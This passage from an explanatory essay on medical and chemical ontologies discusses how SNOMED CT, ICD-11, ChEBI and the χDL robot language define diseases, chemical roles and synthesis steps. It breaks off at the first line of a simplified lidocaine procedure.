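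## SNOMED CT and ICD-11, medical vocabularies built for records and statistics

Doctors write down what they suspect, plan and rule out as well as what their patients have. Many hospitals use SNOMED CT (Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine – Clinical Terms) for these records, so it includes terms that Smith and Ceusters would keep out of a reference ontology. Ceusters and Pengput's *Axiomatizing SNOMED CT Disorders* (2023) reports that it had 358,723 concepts and nearly 1.5 million terms for them in November 2022. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) has a different purpose. Governments use it to count deaths and illnesses, and many health systems also use it for billing. Its eleventh revision, ICD-11, came into effect in 2022.

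From 2010, a joint group from the organizations behind SNOMED CT and ICD-11 tried to give the two systems a common ontology. To do that, the group had to decide what kind of thing a disease term refers to, but SNOMED CT's definitions supported several incompatible answers.

### How SNOMED CT defines a disease

Every SNOMED CT concept has a code, a full name and links to other concepts. About 36.5% of the concepts also have a complete definition in a description logic, a restricted kind of logic in which a program can quickly work out which classes fall under which. The definition for a cancer of the bile ducts is, in slightly shortened form:

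$$
\text{Cholangiocarcinoma of biliary tract} \equiv \text{Disease} \sqcap \exists\,\text{group}.\bigl(\exists\,\text{site}.\text{Biliary tract} \sqcap \exists\,\text{morphology}.\text{Cholangiocarcinoma}\bigr)
$$

Here ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "has some". The concept covers diseases with a site in the biliary tract and, at that site, the abnormal tissue pathologists call cholangiocarcinoma. When a disease has several sites and abnormalities, the "group" keeps each site together with its own abnormality.

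A program called a classifier derives "is a" links from such definitions. A is a B only if every member of A is also a member of B. Researchers depend on these links because they let a search for one disease also return patients whose records have a more specific code. But SNOMED CT's top categories, including "Disease", have no formal definitions, so the definitions the classifier uses don't settle what the members are.

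### Heart defects, patients and record entries

Stefan Schulz, a medical informatician in Freiburg and later Graz (not the Schulz who tested SUMO for contradictions), examined the problem with Ronald Cornet of Amsterdam's Academic Medical Center. In *SNOMED CT's Ontological Commitment* (2009), they took three examples and asked what the members of each would have to be for SNOMED CT's statements about them to be true.

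Tetralogy of Fallot is a combination of four heart problems present at birth: a narrowed pulmonic valve (pulmonic valve stenosis), a hole between the ventricles, an aorta that sits over the hole, and a thickened right ventricle. SNOMED CT defined the tetralogy by joining the four with "and". In description logic, a member of "A and B" must be a member of each, so the classifier classifies every tetralogy of Fallot as a pulmonic valve stenosis. If the terms name heart defects, this is false, because the narrowed valve is only one part of the tetralogy. Schulz and Cornet, using an example from Harold Solbrig, compare this to classifying a traffic light as a kind of red light.

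If the terms name patients, the same statement is true, since every patient with the tetralogy has a narrow valve. It is also true of clinical situations, meaning phases of a patient's life during which the patient has the condition. Schulz (2012), in *SNOMED CT*, a talk to the vocabulary's owners, gave the general rule:

$$
A \sqsubseteq \exists\,\text{hasPart}.B \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{Situation}(A) \sqsubseteq \text{Situation}(B)
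$$

If every A has a B as a part, then every situation with an A is also a situation with a B. Schulz (2010) pointed out in *Ontological Analysis, Ontological Commitment, and Epistemic Contexts* that SNOMED CT puts tetralogy of Fallot under the hole between the ventricles, whereas ICD-10, the previous revision of the ICD, lists the two side by side.

"Denied tonsillectomy" needs yet another interpretation. SNOMED CT represents it as a tonsillectomy with the priority "denied", which makes it a kind of tonsillectomy even though no tonsils were removed. This classification makes sense if the terms name entries in a patient's record or in an operating list, such as the hospital list Schulz and Cornet show with the word "suspended" on it. An entry for a denied tonsillectomy is then one of the tonsillectomy entries.

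Even this treatment does not work for "Tonsillectomy planned." The term is defined as having *some* associated tonsillectomy, which implies that a tonsillectomy exists, but the patient may cancel the operation. Schulz and Cornet accept that the term could represent a plan, but they still consider the "some" claim false.

They also argue that these examples follow from how SNOMED CT is organized. Users could form "denied" versions of 50,000 procedure concepts. The definitions of hundreds of concepts included properties such as "planned", "suspected" or "known absent", and 77,000 procedures and findings had their own constituent parts as parents. SNOMED CT then had a little over 300,000 concepts, so the last pattern affected about a quarter of them.

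They hypothesize that the competing readings come from the practice of coding and documenting care. This is plausible, since a clerk may want a cancelled operation to stay with the operation it concerns, and a doctor searching for narrow valves may want to find the Fallot patients as well. But the hypothesis is based on the patterns themselves, with no record of why anyone adopted them. At least one cause was partly technical. According to Ceusters and Pengput, SNOMED CT's developers introduced groups to stop an early classifier from making mistakes when a definition used the same attribute twice. The developers only later used groups to place "fracture of radius and ulna" under both "fracture of radius" and "fracture of ulna".

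Schulz, Cornet and Spackman (2011) concluded that SNOMED CT implicitly supports at least three commitments: to things that exist independently of any record, to the records themselves, and to clinical situations. They thought all three could remain if people kept them distinct. Spackman worked for the organization that owned SNOMED CT. Héja, Surján and Varga (2008) had been more critical in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*. They compared SNOMED CT with DOLCE and classed its mixing of "is a" with "part of" as an error that impedes formal reasoning.

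In the blocks example, the axioms for "on" allowed an unintended reading alongside the intended one. SNOMED CT has nearly the opposite problem, because some of its axioms are false if the terms mean what their names suggest. Schulz and his colleagues look for a different meaning for the terms that would make these axioms true.

### Choosing situations

In *Competing Interpretations of Disorder Codes in SNOMED CT and ICD*, Schulz, Rector and colleagues (2012) asked whether a disorder code stands for a condition in the body or for the situation in which a patient has it. Four experts reviewed the names, definitions and subtypes of 400 disorder concepts. Schulz reported that about 11% represented situations and that the rest could be read either way. The experts had difficulty agreeing on where the boundary lay.

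Schulz set out three options. The maintainers could rebuild the hierarchy to remove the situations, which would take huge effort and many hard decisions. They could leave open what the codes referred to, which would make many existing links wrong. Or they could treat every disorder code as a situation, which fitted the existing hierarchy. *What's a "disease"?*, a 2015 editorial in the journal *Applied Ontology*, reports that SNOMED's owners and the group harmonizing it with ICD had largely accepted the situation reading.

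So about one term in nine determined how all the others were interpreted, largely because the alternatives were to rebuild a system already in use or leave errors in it. Niles and Pease separated objects from processes in SUMO for a similar reason, which was to reuse existing material.

Interpreting disorders as clinical situations also adds a patient to every disorder. A fracture is a break in a bone, which a museum skeleton can have, but a clinical situation is a phase of a patient's life. This interpretation also involves clinicians' interests, because the conditions in a clinical situation are those "of clinical interest".

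### ICD-11 and the rule that each case counts once

Statisticians need every death or illness to fall into exactly one category, because otherwise the totals will be wrong. Suppose a town records 40 deaths from infections and 30 from lung diseases, and both figures include the same 10 deaths from viral pneumonia, which is both an infection and a lung disease. Adding the figures gives 70 deaths, but only 60 people died. SNOMED CT can list viral pneumonia under both headings, which suits someone searching records, but a list used for counting has to put it under one.

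The ICD uses exclusions and leftover categories to give every case exactly one place. The circulatory chapter excludes infections, tumours and congenital diseases, which have their own chapters. Categories with names such as "other specified" and "unspecified" take the cases that fit nowhere else. In a 2017 version of ICD-11, these made up about a third of the codes in the circulatory and digestive chapters, according to figures in Rodrigues, Schulz and Rector's *Scrutinizing the axiomatic basis of SNOMED CT*. The meaning of a leftover category depends on the rest of its list. An "other specified" tumour of the liver is one of a known type that the list doesn't name, so adding a category changes the meaning of "other" even though the tumours are the same.

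ICD-11's designers separated these rules from the medical content. *What's in a Class?* (Schulz, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2014) describes the design while the World Health Organization was still drafting it. A central pool called the foundation holds the diseases, with text definitions and diagnostic criteria. Its classes can overlap and need not cover every case. The organization derives lists called linearizations from this pool, each for a particular purpose, such as statistics on deaths and illness. Every category in a list has a single parent. Because the counting rule applies to the lists, it doesn't have to distort the foundation, and people with another purpose can have a list with different groupings.

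The lists are also rough in places. One draft placed post-thrombotic syndrome under chronic venous insufficiency, although a patient can have the first without the second. Such cases seemed rare enough to ignore in statistics. The draft also placed suspected, probable and confirmed rabies under rabies, so a patient who turned out not to have rabies would still have a code from the rabies group.

Schulz and colleagues argue that correcting such things to meet ontological standards could make the ICD less useful. Rabies is hard to diagnose, and doctors have to act on a suspicion, so statistics that left out suspected cases would misrepresent medical practice. The ICD has also evolved for more than 120 years, and people who compare health across decades need its categories to change as little as possible.

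### Why the two systems could not share one hierarchy

The joint group first planned to match every class in ICD-11's foundation, apart from some that existed only for navigation, to exactly one class in SNOMED CT. Every parent link in the ICD would follow from SNOMED CT's links. By 2014 Schulz and colleagues had concluded that this could not work for the ICD's lists.

One of their examples is hypertensive heart disease, which is in the ICD's cardiovascular chapter, while high blood pressure caused by pregnancy is in the chapter on pregnancy. An obvious way to express the ICD's exclusion is to start from the SNOMED CT concept and subtract:

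$$
\text{ICD: Hypertensive heart disease} \equiv \text{SNOMED: Hypertensive heart disease} \sqcap \neg\,\text{SNOMED: Gestational hypertension}
$$

Schulz and colleagues object that a program could then infer from the ICD code that the patient is not pregnant. That is a little too strong, since the axiom excludes only gestational hypertension, which a pregnant woman may not have. But the objection holds in a weaker form, because the exclusion is an instruction to coders about where to file a case, and the axiom turns it into a medical fact about the patient.

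One way to connect the ICD and SNOMED CT is to read the ICD's categories as kinds of diagnostic statement and SNOMED CT's disorders as kinds of clinical situation, and then link the two with a query. For example, a query can collect the codes under hypertensive heart disease and remove those that also come under disorders of pregnancy. The query selects codes and is not a statement about the patients who have them.

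This reading also explains the rabies group, because a statement of suspected rabies is a kind of statement about rabies. It is harder to express in description logic. Defining the statement as one about *some* rabies situation implies that such a situation exists. Defining it as one about *only* rabies situations avoids that implication, but a statement about nothing at all would also fit the definition. Schulz and colleagues would prefer a logic that attaches the doubt to the statement, but did not expect such logics to be practical soon.

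In *On beyond Gruber* (2019), Alan Rector, a Manchester computer scientist who took part in this work, Schulz and three other colleagues wrote that they thought the word "ontology" had come to cover too many things in medical computing. They proposed the term "invariants" for the part of a system's background knowledge that holds without exception. The Web Ontology Language suits invariants well, but it treats anything a record leaves out as unknown rather than false (the open-world assumption). The ICD's "other specified" categories need something closer to the opposite assumption, since a case belongs there when none of the listed categories fits. Rector and his colleagues therefore argued for hybrid systems, in which logical axioms state the invariants and queries link them to classifications such as the ICD.

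This supports Gruber's idea that people should design an ontology for a use, but it also shows a limit on what a single ontology can do. Gruber expected programs with different purposes to share one set of definitions. Here, two groups who agree about heart disease still need different categories, because one files each case once and the other wants to find it under every applicable heading.

Even where the two systems used the same names, their definitions often differed. Rodrigues and colleagues matched 788 classes from ICD-11's circulatory and digestive chapters by name to one or more SNOMED CT terms. For 288 of these (37%), SNOMED CT's axioms did not fully represent the meaning of the ICD class. "Constrictive pericarditis", for example, had nothing in its axioms for "constrictive". Essential hypertension is high blood pressure without a known cause, but its axioms did not include the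 absence of a known cause. Two master's students did the matching, one for each chapter, so the exact percentage may depend on their judgment. Many of the mismatched concepts were primitives, so a reader has to get the rest of their meaning from the name.

### Fitting clinical findings into BFO

Around 2020, SNOMED International and the developers of BFO began discussing bringing their systems together. SNOMED International's *Basic Formal Ontology Discussion* records an early exchange among its advisers. Peter Hendler argued that lupus is a useful concept but not a thing in the world, because research may show that it is several diseases or part of a larger one. Schulz replied that some disease processes do meet the current criteria for lupus, so the class has members, even if medicine later divides it.

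Asthma caused a more practical disagreement. In BFO, a tendency to have asthma attacks is a disposition and an attack is an occurrent, so one term cannot cover both. Hendler thought doctors would reject separate codes. Most asthma patients' airways are always somewhat narrowed, and the point at which this becomes an attack is partly subjective. The advisers warn in their draft that clinicians already find SNOMED CT too complex and would look for another terminology if they had to make this distinction.

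In *SNOMED CT and Basic Formal Ontology*, Schulz, Case and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping one code by classifying every clinical finding, including every disorder, as an occurrent that means "having something". "Cholangiocarcinoma of biliary tract" would then mean having such a cancer. They argue that SNOMED CT already works this way, because it has separate terms for the abnormal tissue. Sarcoma, for example, appears both as a disorder and as a "morphologic abnormality", so the disorder term can mean having the tumour and the other term can mean the tumour itself. The proposal also makes the fracture example true, since having a fracture of the radius and ulna is one way of having a fracture of the radius.

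They add that the proposal "defuses" the problem of poorly understood diseases, because "having rheumatoid arthritis" doesn't require a full definition of rheumatoid arthritis. This argument seems weaker, because someone still has to decide which patients have the disease, using the criteria that Hendler expected medicine to throw away. Schulz, Case and colleagues published the full proposal, which is limited to clinical findings, in *Applied Ontology* in 2023.

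Ceusters and Pengput criticized the idea in the same year. A surgeon who reads "cholangiocarcinoma" in a record thinks of a tumour to remove, and on most systems clinicians see only the terms' names. If the terms meant "having" a disease, either the names would be misleading or SNOMED International would have to retire and replace every clinical finding, because its policy forbids changing an existing concept's meaning. They also object that the proposal uses a simplified version of BFO that leaves out the times at which things are true.

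They also found problems in SNOMED CT's existing definitions. Its documentation describes a clinical finding as the active acquisition of information, and all disorders are clinical findings, so a tumour would be an act of acquiring information. SNOMED CT's logic also cannot express negation, so "congenital complete absence of left upper limb" has the left upper limb as its site. By Quine's criterion, a record that uses this term is committed to the existence of the arm that the patient was born without.

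Ceusters and Pengput would leave both systems as they are and connect them with "bridging axioms" in first-order logic. Under the axiom for bile-duct cancer, roughly, if the SNOMED CT term applies, then a physical disorder exists and part of it is in the biliary tract at some time. The axiom leaves open what the SNOMED CT disease itself is, because SNOMED CT has no definition of "disease" to translate. However, *Setting the Scene to Link SNOMED CT to Realism-Based Ontologies*, a related paper also by Pengput and Ceusters, had used an axiom that identified the disease with the tumour.

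The method needs a lot of human work. Of 80,239 disorder concepts, 2,104 had no attributes from which to derive an axiom, even by inheritance, so someone would have to read each name and judge what it meant. Even when a concept has attributes, they often don't settle what it means. For example, SNOMED CT uses the same relation to link atrial fibrillation to the atrium, which quivers, and to the heart's electrical conducting system, where the fault lies.

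SNOMED CT still does its main job, since its users can usually find the words they need. Pengput and Ceusters took 527 distinct kinds of item from the records of 551 people in a Thai cancer-screening programme, and SNOMED CT could express 88% of them precisely. The difficulties begin when a program draws conclusions from the words users choose.

### Missed patients and wrong ones

The most direct harm comes from words that name two kinds of thing. SNOMED CT has one code for malignant lymphoma as a disorder and another for malignant lymphoma as abnormal tissue. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (2018) reports that people annotating medical documents tended to disagree about which code to choose in such cases. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* (2022) warns that doctors may have recorded cancer diagnoses with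 the tissue codes, which are meant for laboratory reports. A researcher who searches only the disorder codes would miss those patients.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured how much a single faulty link can matter. They used the records of about 7 million Americans and took 407 missing links and 48 wrong ones that medical experts had confirmed. For each link, they compared what a search found with what it would find after a repair. Some of their larger differences were:

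| Search | Fault in the hierarchy | Patients found | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| arthritis of knee | leaves out osteoarthritis of knee | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| peptic ulcer without bleeding or perforation | leaves out gastric ulcer without bleeding or perforation | 24,122 | 100,349 |
| toxic metabolic encephalopathy | includes metabolic encephalopathy | 192,904 | 68,056 |
| disturbance in content of thought | includes any finding about content of thought | 212,681 | 8 |

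Other faults hardly mattered. A missing link for inflammatory breast cancer cost one search 34 patients out of 60,272.

Hao and colleagues did not sort the faults by cause. The knee example may be a plain omission, but the last two rows look more like disagreements about meaning. SNOMED CT listed both toxic and metabolic encephalopathy (disorders of the brain) under "toxic metabolic encephalopathy". That would be right if the name meant "toxic or metabolic". The experts rejected both links and wanted the combined term to come under "toxic encephalopathy", which fits "toxic and metabolic". In the last row, a finding about someone's thoughts could presumably be that they are normal, so it need not be a disturbance. The link makes sense only if "finding" means that a doctor has found something wrong.

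Nobody seems to have measured how much harm comes from unclear commitment alone. That would require following information from the clinician who enters a code to the person who acts on it, and checking that both understood it the same way. *What's a "disease"?* noted in 2015 that such testing was difficult and that, as far as its author knew, nobody had done it at scale for any major coding system. The editorial gives the example of "subdural hematoma", which doctors almost always use to mean a blood clot inside the skull, though the term can also cover clots in the spine. A reader who takes the general term in its usual sense could make a life-threatening mistake.

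SNOMED International is now removing one source of such mistakes, terms of the form "X without Y". Its *Clinical Finding and Disorder Naming Conventions* explains that this wording indicates a lack of data about Y and does not specifically exclude it. Editors will withdraw most of these terms as ambiguous, and anyone who wants a new one must explain how it differs from "X". The ulcer search in the table uses terms of this form. A researcher who assumed that its 24,122 patients had no bleeding might be counting some whose doctors had not recorded whether they bled.

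## ChEBI, which separates what a chemical is from what people use it for

Clinicians' interests shape definitions throughout SNOMED CT, so deleting one branch would not remove them. Deleting a branch looks more promising in ChEBI (Chemical Entities of Biological Interest), an ontology of small molecules that has a separate branch for the uses people make of chemicals. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) first released ChEBI in 2004. The June 2026 release contains 224,691 terms, according to EMBL-EBI's record *Chemical Entities of Biological Interest*.

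### Structure, role and use

*ChEBI in 2016* (Hastings, Owen and colleagues, 2016) describes two main hierarchies, one that classifies chemicals by shared structural features and one that classifies roles. A relation called "has role" links each chemical to the roles curators have recorded for it.

ChEBI divides *role* into three branches. A chemical role, such as acid, is one that a molecule plays in a chemical context, and a biological role, such as hormone, is one that it plays in a biological context. The third branch is *application*, which ZFIN, a zebrafish database that reproduces ChEBI's terms, lists with the definition "Intended use of the molecular entity or part thereof by humans."

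ChEBI's notion of a role is wider than BFO's, which excludes dispositions. *Drugs in ChEBI* (2010), which ChEBI's team wrote for a W3C conference call, describes "role" as a catch-all for dispositional properties. The Industrial Ontologies Foundry nevertheless places ChEBI's notion under BFO's "role" in its term *molecular entity role*. One of the term's examples is EDTA binding metal ions. This looks like a disposition by BFO's test, because EDTA can't lose the ability to bind them unless its structure changes.

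The division between biology and use goes back to ChEBI's early days. An undated curation note, signed Michael, proposes changes to the existing "function" and "application" headings. Michael suggested renaming "function" to "biological role" and wrote definitions for terms under both headings. ZFIN's *herbicide* page still has the note's definition of herbicide, "A substance used to destroy plant pests".

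Michael and a colleague, Kirill, disagreed about where some terms belonged. Michael wanted to merge food with nutrients, but Kirill replied that food belonged with the applications, partly because the body hardly metabolises some components of food. They also disagreed about the heading "health care products", a question that chemical analysis could not have settled. Michael disliked the heading because scientists also give drugs to laboratory animals, and Kirill answered that this doesn't change their use as drugs.

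### Glyphosate

ChEBI's *glyphosate* entry describes the weedkiller sold as Roundup. In July 2026 it had these classifications, along with links to glyphosate's charged forms:

| Relation | Term | Where the term belongs |
|---|---|---|
| is a | phosphonic acid | structure |
| is a | glycine derivative | structure |
| has role | EC 2.5.1.19 inhibitor | biological role |
| has role | herbicide | application |
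| has role | agrochemical | application |

EC 2.5.1.19 is the code for EPSPS, an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids. Glyphosate blocks this enzyme. Of the five rows, only the last two depend on people having farmed.

So far the separation works, but the entry also displays roles that glyphosate inherits from its structural classes. One of these is "fungicide", which appears both as a biological role and as an application. It probably comes from phosphonic acid, which has the role of fungicide on its page in Planteome, a plant biology database that also reproduces ChEBI. Software passes that role down to everything classed as a phosphonic acid.

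Glyphosate probably shouldn't be in that class. The definition of phosphonic acid describes a single small molecule whose phosphorus bonds to a hydrogen atom, whereas glyphosate's bonds to carbon. Hill, Adams and colleagues (2013) explain in *Dovetailing biology and chemistry* that ChEBI uses singular names for particular molecules and plural names for families, so "pyridine" is one compound and "pyridines" are all the compounds that contain its ring. Glyphosate seems to be under the singular term instead of the plural, which would also explain why the entry shows an organic compound as an "inorganic acid".

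Correcting the slip would leave a more general problem. Members of a chemical family often share properties such as acidity because they share a structure, but they don't necessarily share a use. Farmers may spray one member on fungi and have no use for another.

### Deleting the application branch

Deleting "application" and everything under it to rid ChEBI of human purposes could also remove biological information. Planteome's *fungicide* page gives the term two parents, pesticide (an application) and antifungal agent (a biological role). If curators had recorded that a compound kills fungi only by calling it a fungicide, that fact would be lost with the term. But keeping the term would retain a human purpose, since it refers to substances "used to destroy fungal pests".

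Antifeedants have the opposite problem. Michael defined an antifeedant as a chemical that makes an animal less inclined to feed, which could describe a compound in a leaf that deters caterpillars. But Michael also made antifeedant a child of pesticide, and ChEBI's *pesticide* entry still lists it that way. By the definitions, the leaf compound has an intended use by humans, and deleting the branch would also delete the fact that the compound deters caterpillars. The same entry lists haedoxan, a plant compound, as a kind of pesticide instead of something that has the role of pesticide, which, read literally, makes a molecule a kind of intended use.

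ChEBI places other human purposes outside the branch. "Food component" now comes under biological roles, despite Kirill's view of food. ZFIN's *pharmacological role* page defines the term as a biological role concerning how a drug's interactions affect its "medicinal properties". The biological roles that ChEBI's team listed in 2010 included "fixative", a substance that preserves tissue so that people can examine it. ChEBI even has a class of chemicals, *antibiotic fungicide*, whose members are antifungal antibiotics that somebody has used as fungicides, so an antibiotic could join the class without any change in its structure or its effect on fungi.

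A missing role in ChEBI is weak evidence that a chemical does nothing, because the roles recorded depend on what curators had time and money to add. ChEBI received six months' funding in 2009 to add data from DrugBank, a database of medicines, and after that its four curators added drugs as other work allowed. Edwards, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *An immunologically friendly classification of non-peptidic ligands*, found similar gaps when they adapted ChEBI for the Immune Epitope Database, which records what the immune system recognizes. They reviewed 2,333 chemicals that had no role apart from immunological ones. For 710 (30%), they found a clear role, such as antibiotic, dye or pesticide. They marked the other 1,623 as having no role, because people had studied them only for the immune response. Some of these were carbohydrates from mammals or microbes, which may well do something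 in the organisms that make them.

The deletion would also leave the choice of molecules unchanged. According to OBO Foundry's *Chemical Entities of Biological Interest* page, the ontology covers only products of nature and synthetic products "used to intervene in the processes of living organisms". A synthetic compound qualifies because of what people do with it. ChEBI has also taken data from collections of drugs and of chemicals found in the human body. A program given only the structures would still have a sample weighted towards medicine, and might infer something about people from that alone.

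Even the classification by structure has changed to suit its users. A nucleotide, one of the building blocks of DNA, contains a sugar and at least one phosphate group. Hill and colleagues point out that a carbohydrate biochemist would call it a carbohydrate, while an organic chemist might call it a phosphoric ester, and that both are chemically correct. But if ChEBI classified nucleotides as carbohydrates, a program would classify adding a phosphate to one as carbohydrate metabolism, which biologists would reject because the sugar doesn't change. ChEBI therefore replaced the "is a" links between a nucleotide and its constituents with a weaker relation. A search for human terms would not find the purpose behind this change, because the change doesn't involve an intended use.

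Wishart, Girod and colleagues (2022) mix natural functions and human uses in *ChemFOnt*, their ontology of chemical functions. It defines a role as a chemical's purpose or function, "either naturally or as intended by humans", and places one compound's role as a marker of kidney disease under industrial applications. They began with environmental chemistry and added or changed categories as they took on food and metabolism. ChEBI separates nature and use more clearly, but deleting one branch would not remove all the human purposes from it.

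### How the Gene Ontology uses ChEBI's roles

Many terms in the Gene Ontology mention chemicals. By October 2012 its developers had defined 4,403 terms using ChEBI's chemical entities. "Carbohydrate binding", for example, is binding that has some carbohydrate as its input. The developers could not use ChEBI's roles in the same way. In "hormone secretion", for example, the thing secreted must be a substance, but ChEBI treats "hormone" as a role.

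Roles also depend on context. Acetylcholine acts as a neurotransmitter in the brain and as a hormone in other tissues, and ChEBI lists both roles. If the Gene Ontology followed those links, all secretion of acetylcholine would count as neurotransmitter secretion, even when it acts as a hormone. Hill and colleagues left this problem for a separate project.

Gene Ontology's *Extensions/substance by role*, a page on the project's wiki, describes a workaround. Its authors complain that ChEBI's role hierarchy "currently mixes applications, biological contexts, chemical properties". They create a class of substances for every ChEBI role, in a set called GOCHE, and split "has role" into three relations, one for each kind of role. For antibiotics the definition is

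$$
\text{Substance with antibiotic application} \equiv \text{Molecular entity} \sqcap \exists\,\text{has\_application}.\text{Antibiotic}
$$

This gives the Gene Ontology a substance to refer to, and the name shows which kind of role is involved. Biological contexts need more care because some organisms metabolise dopamine but have no nervous system. The Gene Ontology therefore doesn't treat all dopamine metabolism as neurotransmitter metabolism, and adds a narrower class for dopamine metabolism involved in neurotransmission.

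In description logic, "glyphosate has role herbicide" is a claim about every molecule of glyphosate, including those a chemist makes only to study their crystals. The wiki's English wording avoids this problem by describing a substance with herbicide application as any entity "of a class that is used by humans as a herbicide". The chemist's molecules qualify because other people spray the same compound on weeds. But the formal pattern, as in the antibiotic example, doesn't capture this better account, because it still assigns the application to the individual molecule.

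GOCHE makes human purposes easier to see without removing them. One of the terms it supports is "response to fungicide". A fungus responds to a molecule in the same way whether a farmer sprayed it or a neighbouring plant made it, so this term groups responses by how people use the chemicals that cause them.

Edwards and colleagues took much the same approach for immunologists, with classes such as "hormone compound", where a user can find progesterone without knowing that it is a 20-oxo-steroid. They also shortened the structural hierarchy, where glucose had been 18 levels down. In a test with six immunologists from their own team, nobody found more than two of ten chemicals in the old version within the time allowed, while some found as many as eight in the new one. The test doesn't separate the effects of the roles and the shorter hierarchy, but it suggests why a chemist's classification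 was not enough for immunologists.

### Replacing a role with a mechanism

The ChEBI Integrated Role Ontology (CHIRO) goes further by recording what a chemical acts on. It links ChEBI's roles to classes in other ontologies. For example, it links the role "ATP synthase inhibitor" to the enzyme activity that the chemical blocks. *Extension of Roles in the ChEBI Ontology* (Hoyt, Mungall and colleagues, 2020) reports that CHIRO had only about 200 entries, which curators had written by hand before resources ran out.

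Hoyt and colleagues extended the idea with a simple rule. ChEBI records that the compound CBL0137 has the role "p53 activator". A curator adds that this role is about directly activating the protein made by the gene TP53, and a program can then conclude that CBL0137 directly activates that protein. In general, for a chemical c, a role r and a protein p:

$$
\text{has role}(c,r) \land \text{role for directly activates}(r,p) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{directly activates}(c,p)
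$$

The same pattern covers inhibition and other effects, and the target can be something other than a protein, such as a biological pathway or a disease. By June 2020 they had treated 828 roles this way, and about 800 remained. Applying the rule throughout the hierarchies of chemicals and targets produced more than 425,000 new relationships.

Hoyt and colleagues left out ChEBI's chemical roles, as well as applications they considered irrelevant, such as "dye" and "protecting group". Many of the roles they did treat already named a mechanism. For enzyme inhibitors, a program could often read the enzyme's code number from the role's name. These figures therefore don't mean that half of ChEBI's human purposes turned out to be mechanisms. Roles named after a benefit are harder. CHIRO connects "anti-arrhythmia drug" to arrhythmia, an abnormal heartbeat. This link identifies the drug's purpose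 but no molecule it acts on. Sometimes a more specific link isn't possible. ChEBI's team noted in 2010 that a drug always has a classification from the system that approved it, but that its mode of action is not always known.

Glyphosate is an easy case, because ChEBI lists its mechanism as well as its use. Someone could delete "herbicide" from its entry and keep "EC 2.5.1.19 inhibitor", whose definition mentions only enzymes. Replacing "herbicide" in general would require a list of targets, since other herbicides block other enzymes or interfere with photosynthesis.

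A list of molecular targets would not pick out the same chemicals as the term "herbicide". In ChEBI's definition, glyphosate is the only herbicide that targets the enzyme EPSPS. If that is right, other EPSPS inhibitors are not herbicides, perhaps because they can't get into a leaf or because nobody has tried them on weeds. The list would also not explain why each target is on it. If chemists discovered a weedkiller with a new target, a person who knew what herbicides are for would add the target, but a program with only the list would have no basis for doing so. Someone rewriting a task to remove human terms may prefer the list because it leaves out what herbicides are for.

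The Gold Book of IUPAC, the international body that standardizes chemical names, defines a herbicide as a "Substance intended to kill plants". ChEBI's definition refers to "plant pests", and a plant is a pest only if somebody doesn't want it there. A definition that doesn't depend on people might cover any substance that can kill plants. This would keep the effect, which the list of targets loses, but it would also include table salt and diesel. Requiring the substance to spare crops would exclude those two, but it would also exclude glyphosate, which kills most ordinary crops. It would also make the definition depend on people again, because a crop is a plant that somebody wants.

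## χDL, a task language for chemistry robots

χDL (Chemical Description Language, also written XDL) is a task language for instructions for making chemicals. Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow created it for the Chemputer, a robot that uses pumps and valves to move liquids between ordinary laboratory glassware. Such instructions might not need terms like "herbicide", which are in a separate branch of ChEBI, because a chemist can make glyphosate without knowing that anyone sprays it on weeds.

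Mehr, Craven and colleagues designed χDL when each make of robot had its own instruction set and published syntheses were in prose, with gaps that an experienced chemist had to fill. They wanted a language that any suitable robot could run and that chemists who don't program could read and correct (*A universal system for digitization and automatic execution of the chemical synthesis literature*, 2020). They therefore chose a vocabulary close to the one chemists use to write up their work. χDL has few terms for what people do with a finished chemical, but several that depend on which chemical they are trying to get.

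### From prose to pump movements

A χDL file lists reagents, vessels and steps. Each step has a name, such as Add, and properties, such as the vessel to use and the amount to put in it. The language had 44 kinds of step in 2020. Its vessels are abstract, so "reactor" may mean a round flask on one robot and a heated filter on another.

To run the file, a chemist also needs a description of the robot as a graph whose nodes are pieces of equipment and whose connections are mostly tubes. A compiler matches each vessel in the file to a piece of equipment and reports anything missing or unsuitable. It then breaks each step into smaller ones until it reaches operations that the hardware can perform. "Recrystallize", for example, becomes heating, stirring and cooling. The compiler also adds operations that the chemist didn't write, such as rinsing the shared tubing between liquids. *Digitization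 and validation of a chemical synthesis literature database in the ChemPU* (Rohrbach, Šiaučiulis and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger collection, in which the average procedure has 20 steps that expand to 266 operations.

χDL has format rules where other ontologies have axioms. A checking program can reject a file that uses an unknown step or leaves out a required property, but these rules say little about what the steps mean. The compiler supplies much of the rest. If two chemists understand "Evaporate" differently, the same robot will still do the same thing for both of them. SUMO's comments have no such effect on a program that reasons from its axioms.

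### Cronin's four stages

Cronin told the magazine Chemistry World that he had developed an ontology for organic synthesis with four kinds of step: reaction, workup, separation and purification. He thought chemists making molecules rarely do anything else. *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics* (Hammer, Leonov and colleagues, 2021) gives nearly the same list for batch reactions, with "isolation" in place of "separation". A longer synthesis repeats the sequence, using the products of one round as the reagents of the next.

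The restriction to batch reactions excludes reactions that chemists run continuously in narrow tubes, which Hammer and colleagues say are harder to describe in a universal way. The four stages also leave out checking what is in the flask, which Rohrbach and colleagues had to do before they could tell whether a procedure had worked. Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma 5.0* reports that in April 2026 the group published a proof that robots of this kind can synthesize molecules, which the group presents as making possible a single programming language for synthesis.

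Of the four stages, reaction comes closest to a purely chemical category, since a reaction happens when some substances turn into others. Workup and purification depend on what the chemist is trying to make, because they remove whatever the chemist doesn't want, and two chemists may want different substances from the same flask.

*Large language models for chemistry robotics* (Yoshikawa, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the χDL documentation that the Toronto team gave to a language model. The documentation groups most of the steps by type of handling, under headings such as stirring, temperature control and filtration. Many of these steps are not specific to synthesis, and Add and Stir mean the same in a kitchen as in a laboratory. The team's test procedures include boiling pasta, and the team had a robot arm mix lemonade from a χDL plan.

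### A short procedure, line by line

Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, was one of the first compounds that the Glasgow group made using χDL. The procedure below is a simplified version of their account of the second half of the synthesis. It omits quantities, and the heating time is made up. The reactor already contains an intermediate from the first half.

```
1  <Add vessel="reactor" reagent="diethylamine"/>
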